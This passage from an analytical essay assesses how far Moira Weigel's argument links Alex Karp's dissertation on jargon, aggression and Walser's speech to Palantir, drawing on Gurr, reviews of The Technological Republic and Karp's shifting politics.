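The German text shows signs of haste throughout. Karp left a row of dots where Lévy's first name should be. In the introduction he presents Plessner's book twice, repeating one sentence almost word for word, and in the third chapter he writes "needless to say" in English in the middle of a German sentence. Most tellingly, in his discussion of needs he starts a numbered list and stops after the first item, just where he should have been working out what Walser's audience really wanted. He may therefore have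 never finished the answer, rather than deciding to leave it out. Weigel mentions the possibility of haste, but then calls Karp's avoidance of judgement a "decision" and a "choice", and finds it all the more striking because he comes from a Jewish family.

### How much of the charge survives

Weigel is right that Karp gave up the purpose of Adorno's criticism, and Karp's own warning about critical rigour supports her. His dissertation doesn't explain what would have to change in German society for people to stop needing jargon, and he shows little interest in finding out once he has a concept he can apply. Weigel's claim that he repeats Heidegger's error is much weaker, because it depends on leaving out both his explicit denial and the chapter on German history.

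Her claim that nothing critical remains is also too strong. In a footnote, Karp complains that Adorno keeps revealing his values while questioning the means that could justify them. Karp instead asks whether people enjoy the equal standing that a democracy promises its members, a standard he finds easier to defend. He says briefly that Walser's speech fails this standard, and gives Bubis as an example of someone it shut out. The standard is more liberal than Marxist. It allows Karp to object when a speaker excludes people from the democratic community, but it gives him no reason to ask, as Adorno would have, whether the society they are excluded from is itself a form of domination.

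## Does the dissertation help to explain Palantir?

Weigel connects the dissertation to the company in four ways. She says that Karp reinterpreted critical theory in a way that legitimates his later work, and that he and Thiel share a belief about violence. She also sees a similarity between Karp's reading of Walser's speech and the way Palantir's software searches records. Finally, she thinks data analysis in general can work like the jargon Adorno attacked. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

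### An ideology before the company

Weigel writes that, shortly before Palantir began developing its tools for identifying people, the dissertation "articulated an ideology of these processes". To show this, she would need a passage in which Karp defends watching or identifying people, or a later occasion on which he used the dissertation's ideas to defend the company, but she cites neither. Her evidence is that Karp and his partners founded Palantir soon after he submitted the dissertation, and that the dissertation lacks Adorno's critical purpose. Someone who no longer uses critical theory to free people from domination has no theoretical reason to refuse a contract with the police.

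This shows only that the dissertation would not have stopped Karp from running Palantir, and most dissertations would not have stopped him either. Karp did keep one standard for criticism, the equal status that a democracy promises its members. Palantir's opponents could have quoted it against him, but it would not have helped them much over immigration, because it protects members without settling who counts as a member.

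### Thiel, Girard and violence

According to Weigel, Karp and Thiel both regard the desire to commit violence as a permanent, founding fact of human life, and think it shapes language and groups without people noticing. Thiel credits these ideas to René Girard, a French theorist he studied with at Stanford. Girard held that people learn what to want by copying each other, so they come to want the same things and become rivals. The rivalry spreads until the group blames a single victim for its troubles, and killing or expelling this scapegoat restores peace. In 2006 Thiel's foundation set up Imitatio, an institute to promote Girard's work.

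Like Girard, Karp expects a group to unite against an outsider and to misunderstand its own reasons, and he gives Bubis much the same role that Girard gives the scapegoat. But Girard traces violence to imitation, while Karp traces it to a drive. Girard also thinks the group has no peace until it finds its victim. Karp, following Parsons, thinks shared norms hold a society together, and he treats aggression as something that makes those norms easier to bear. The word "founding" therefore suits Thiel better than the Karp of 2002.

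Karp later sounded more like Thiel. The New Republic's *Alex Karp’s War for the West* reports that in a February 2025 letter to shareholders, he quoted the political scientist Samuel Huntington's view that the West rose through "its superiority in applying organized violence". But Huntington was writing about power between civilisations, and a quotation from 2025 is poor evidence of what Karp believed as a student.

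Weigel also finds an overlap between Karp's case study and Thiel's complaints about political correctness. In *The Diversity Myth* (1995), Thiel and David Sacks defended a Stanford law student who had shouted anti-gay slurs outside a resident tutor's home. The student explained that he wanted listeners to feel they could "say a little more". In Karp's account, Walser's audience felt a similar relief. But the student broke a rule openly, whereas jargon, as Karp describes it, works because the speaker formally keeps the rule. Weigel also grants that Karp did not celebrate Walser as Thiel and his associates have sometimes celebrated such provocations.

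The partnership also has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require a theory of aggression. According to NonZero Newsletter, the two men became friends at Stanford by arguing about politics and philosophy, and they shared a reverence for civil liberties and a belief in the superiority of Western civilisation.

### Patterns in speech and patterns in data

According to Weigel, Karp claimed that by tracing patterns of rhetoric he could reveal hidden identities and affinities, and the urge to violence latent in them. She thinks this anticipates Palantir's tools. She calls the connection an irony, so she may mean only that the two look alike in hindsight. If she means that the dissertation influenced the software, she would need evidence such as a design document or a colleague's recollection, and she cites none.

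Even the resemblance is loose. Karp already knew who Walser was and what he had said. He tried to work out what the words did for the listeners by interpreting pronouns and the history of German Lutheranism. Palantir's software connects records whose meaning the customer has already defined. An engineer can use a serial number to find every car with the same airbag, without a theory of what anyone unconsciously wants. Detectives and doctors also look for hidden connections, and nobody would trace their methods to the Frankfurt School.

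### The loan model

Weigel's claim that data analysis can itself be a kind of jargon would be just as true or false if someone other than Karp ran Palantir. The evidence for it has to come from how people build and use predictive models.

In her example, a lender uses a model to help assess loan applications. Its makers trained it on past records that include postcodes and mortgage default rates. To use invented numbers, suppose that 8% of borrowers in one postcode defaulted and 3% in another, and that the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 5%. Two applicants have the same income, savings and debts, but live in different postcodes. If the model relies heavily on postcodes, it will recommend lending to one and refusing the other.

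The 8% could have many causes. A factory may have closed, or earlier lenders may have charged residents more because of their race, which made the loans harder to repay. The model's prediction is the same either way, because it receives the same postcode and the same defaults. This makes what other people did to a neighbourhood look like a fact about an applicant who lives there, and the applicant may not find out that the postcode was decisive.

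Adorno objected to a similar step in Heidegger, who turned a housing shortage into a truth about human existence. Weigel points out that with data the error has direct consequences, because powerful institutions act on the predictions. If lenders refuse people in a postcode, fewer of them can buy or refinance a home, and the area may decline further. The lenders also never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. But the predictions rest on a particular history, so for Weigel they need not come true.

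Weigel's argument about history is convincing, and it is the best part of her case against data analysis. Her comparison with jargon is less exact, because jargon consoles people who long to belong somewhere and a credit score doesn't. The two are more alike in how obvious they seem. Karp wrote that Walser's listeners found his claims self-evident, and Weigel thinks computed results have the same aura. But that depends on who is using them, since a bank that tests its model for unfair refusals doesn't regard the results as beyond question.

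A loan model is also a different kind of tool from the record-linking software that Palantir described to investors. The immigration system Palantir built for ICE would have been a closer example. In such a system, a relative who comes forward to take in a child can become a link to someone who crossed the border, and agents can follow that link without asking why the family was apart. According to Toscano's *They Build to Dominate*, Weigel said in a podcast interview in late 2020 that a kind of "ontological power" sets Palantir apart from Google or Amazon. Ontology is the philosophical study of what exists, and programmers also use the word for the list of objects and relationships that a system recognises. Whoever writes the list decides what a person can count as. Palantir's customers write much of it themselves, so they share the power and the blame.

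### Gurr's objection

The literary scholar Jens Martin Gurr made the most direct objection to Weigel in a July 2026 post for KWI Blog. He rejects two easier explanations of Karp's career, that he sold out for money and that Habermas's refusal to supervise him turned him against universities. He calls Weigel's essay arguably the most interesting attempt to link the dissertation to the company, but finds it "simultaneously too complex and too simple". He thinks she overstates how far Karp's search for psychological patterns foreshadows pattern-detecting software, and misses Karp's habit of presenting himself as a Hegelian who can make contradictions disappear.

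Gurr thinks Karp treats security and civil liberties as opposed ideas, and Palantir's software as a third that ends their conflict and keeps what was right in each. Hegel's word for this kind of resolution is *Aufhebung*, from a German verb that can mean to cancel, to preserve or to lift up.

Most of Gurr's evidence comes from interviews. When an interviewer asked Karp in 2009 about the tension between using large amounts of data and protecting civil liberties, he answered, "Remove the contradiction and move forward." At the Munich Security Conference in 2018, Karp said that Hegel's idea of *Aufhebung* had strongly influenced both him and Thiel. In a 2022 Palantir promotional video, he spoke of working "in a Hegelian way". Gurr traces the habit back to the dissertation, listing seven pages that mention Hegel or use the word *aufgehoben*. He suggests that Karp has gone from being a left Hegelian,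 like the young critics of religion who led to Marx, to being a right Hegelian, like the defenders of the Prussian state.

Unlike Weigel, Gurr can cite Karp himself using philosophy to explain Palantir, in public and more than once. He has difficulty connecting those interviews to the 2002 dissertation. As he acknowledges, Hegel is missing from its bibliography, and Karp never refers to a specific text by him. Gurr takes Hegel's name as shorthand for dialectical thinking. But *aufgehoben* is also an everyday German word for something cancelled or in safe keeping, and Hegel was bound to come up in a chapter on Walser, who quotes him. Karp could also have picked up the idea during his ten years in Frankfurt without putting it in his dissertation.

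The interviews are not very Hegelian either. In 2009 Karp called his answer "the ultimate Silicon Valley solution". In the 2022 video he added that the contradiction between data protection and fighting terrorism "does not exist anyway", in which case Palantir had nothing to reconcile. Gurr says his argument hardly depends on whether Karp believes any of this. That is fair if Gurr is describing a sales pitch, and he wants scholars to recognise such pitches as a "dual use" of the humanities, by analogy with technologies that have both peaceful and military uses. But a sales pitch is weak evidence of why Karp built the company.

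Gurr also says Karp habitually has his cake and eats it, which sounds more like jargon than like Hegel. A speaker of jargon affirms a rule while voicing the wish it forbids, and the statement works because nobody resolves the contradiction. If Karp took anything from the dissertation into his defence of Palantir, it seems more likely to be this use of unresolved contradiction.

### *The Technological Republic*

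Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, a Palantir executive, published *The Technological Republic* in February 2025. They complain that engineers, who once worked with the military on great national projects, now build apps for shopping and food delivery. As Kainoa Lowman explains in *Washington Monthly*, they blame academics who took apart the idea of Western civilisation from the 1950s on and offered no shared identity to replace it.

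John Ganz, who reviewed the book for Bloomberg, discussed Weigel's essay in his newsletter, Unpopular Front. He found it odd that Karp had studied how aggressive rhetoric binds a community together and then written a cliché-ridden book urging America to rearm. Ganz asks whether Karp was deliberately using jargon, in the dissertation's technical sense, to create his own *Volksgemeinschaft*, the Nazis' term for a racially united national community. He answers, "Maybe, but the rhetoric is not stirring!" He has no direct evidence of Karp's intentions. He also suspects that Karp and his co-author used AI to write the book, partly because ChatGPT told him so, which is weak evidence. If they did, the clichés may have little to do with Karp's theory.

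The book's passage on Walser is better evidence. According to The New Republic, Karp and Zamiska retell the affair near the end without mentioning that it was the subject of Karp's dissertation. They write that Walser expressed "the forbidden desires and feelings of a nation" and so relieved "an immense amount of internal dissonance" in his audience. This explanation is nearly the same as Karp's concept of jargon from 23 years earlier.

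The magazine's reviewer thinks the authors treat the speech as an example to follow. Lowman thinks that Karp "appears to sympathize" with the speech, though he had not condoned it in the dissertation. Lowman quotes a phrase about "the yoke of an enforced remembrance", but Karp may be paraphrasing Walser there, as he was in the dissertation's last sentence. (The New Republic repeats Weigel's misleading version of that last sentence, in which Walser convinced his listeners.) The passage proves that Karp kept the idea, but not that he took up Walser's cause.

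The reviewers pay less attention to Parsons, though the book's view of society resembles his. In Lowman's summary, Karp and Zamiska believe that common myths, religious beliefs and experiences such as military service once bound Americans together and made engineers want to serve the country. In 2002 Karp complained that Parsons's picture of a common culture underrated hostility towards outsiders. Judging by the reviews, he now wants to restore that common culture and says little about outsiders.

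### Has Karp changed his politics?

In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X. Collins (2026) reprints it in *The Brains of the Firm; or a lack thereof?* with a hostile reply to each point. The summary begins by claiming that Silicon Valley owes the country "a moral debt" and that its engineers must take part in national defence, then attacks "the tyranny of the apps". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* that the company also described some cultures in those terms. A critical blog post, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, highlights a call to rearm Germany and Japan.

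Much of this continues the argument of Karp's 2020 letter to investors, but the dissertation's ideas are harder to find in it. In the dissertation, Karp used Simmel's stranger to show that people mistake their own conventions for the natural order, which ought to make anyone hesitate to rank cultures.

Karp denies that he has changed. "I didn't shift my politics," he said in a late 2025 interview that Gurr quotes. Semafor's *Is Alex Karp for real?* reports that interviewers regularly ask him about it, and that he tends to answer with a monologue on borders, Israel and the hypocrisy of the far left. He makes his case partly by defining "progressive" narrowly, as protecting the working class. He claims that no progressive has ever believed in an open border, which would let him count helping ICE as progressive.

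The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Karp's opinions shifted, especially after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Karp told CNBC in February 2025 that he had been a Democrat for most of his life but now saw himself as somewhat outside the party. *Here's Palantir CEO Alex Karp Wearing a Keffiyeh in College* (Wright, 2026) presents a yearbook photograph of Karp in a Palestinian scarf as a further sign of change, though a student's clothing is weak evidence of his politics.

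Karp's party loyalties clearly shifted, but in 2019, when he still backed the Democrats, he was already criticizing companies that refused to work with the state. This supports Weigel's view that his left-wing label was compatible with nationalism, but it doesn't show that the dissertation made them compatible. Hamas's 2023 attack on Israel and Palantir's contracts with the second Trump administration could explain the later shift on their own.

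### Other readers, and Weigel's second explanation

Other writers have mostly cited the essay without testing its argument. Toscano praises Weigel for writing "illuminatingly" about Karp's "perverse appropriations of critical theory". Flaming Hydra's *PODCAST! The Book that Should Have Been a MAGA Hat*, an episode about the 22 points, lists her essay and the dissertation among the works its hosts mention.

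Casanovas Romeu (2025) offers a separate reading of the German text in *La regimentación tecnológica*, an article in the Spanish journal *Teknokultura*. In this reading, Karp accepts aggression as a natural fact and lets it guide and enable people's conduct, and his ideas help to legitimate the use of AI in war. This comes close to Weigel's claim about legitimation, but it rests partly on a mistranslation. In his first sentence, Karp calls irrational statements *triebentlastend*, meaning that they relieve the drives. Casanovas Romeu translates this as *impulsor*, "driving", and explains Freud's *Trieb* with the English word "driver". This turns a theory of how people relieve their drives into a theory of what motivates them, which is much easier to connect with an aggressive company.

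Neither Karp nor Palantir appears to have replied to Weigel publicly. Karp has described the dissertation as "a critique of Heidegger from a structuralist perspective", according to NonZero Newsletter. That description doesn't mention Parsons, Walser or aggression, or connect the dissertation with Palantir.

Weigel doesn't appear to have returned to the subject at length since the podcast interview, which Future Histories (2020) released on 29 November 2020, two months after Palantir's listing. In *Moira Weigel on Palantir, Tech-Nationalism & Aggression in the Life-World*, Weigel and Groos (2020) discussed a split in the technology industry between more liberal companies, such as Google, and more reactionary ones, such as Palantir. Weigel explained the split by the companies' business models as well as their leaders' ideas, and argued that the growth of cloud computing favours the reactionary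 side. The explanation from business models depends much less on the dissertation, because a company that sold so much to governments had good reason to praise the nation, whatever its chief executive had studied.
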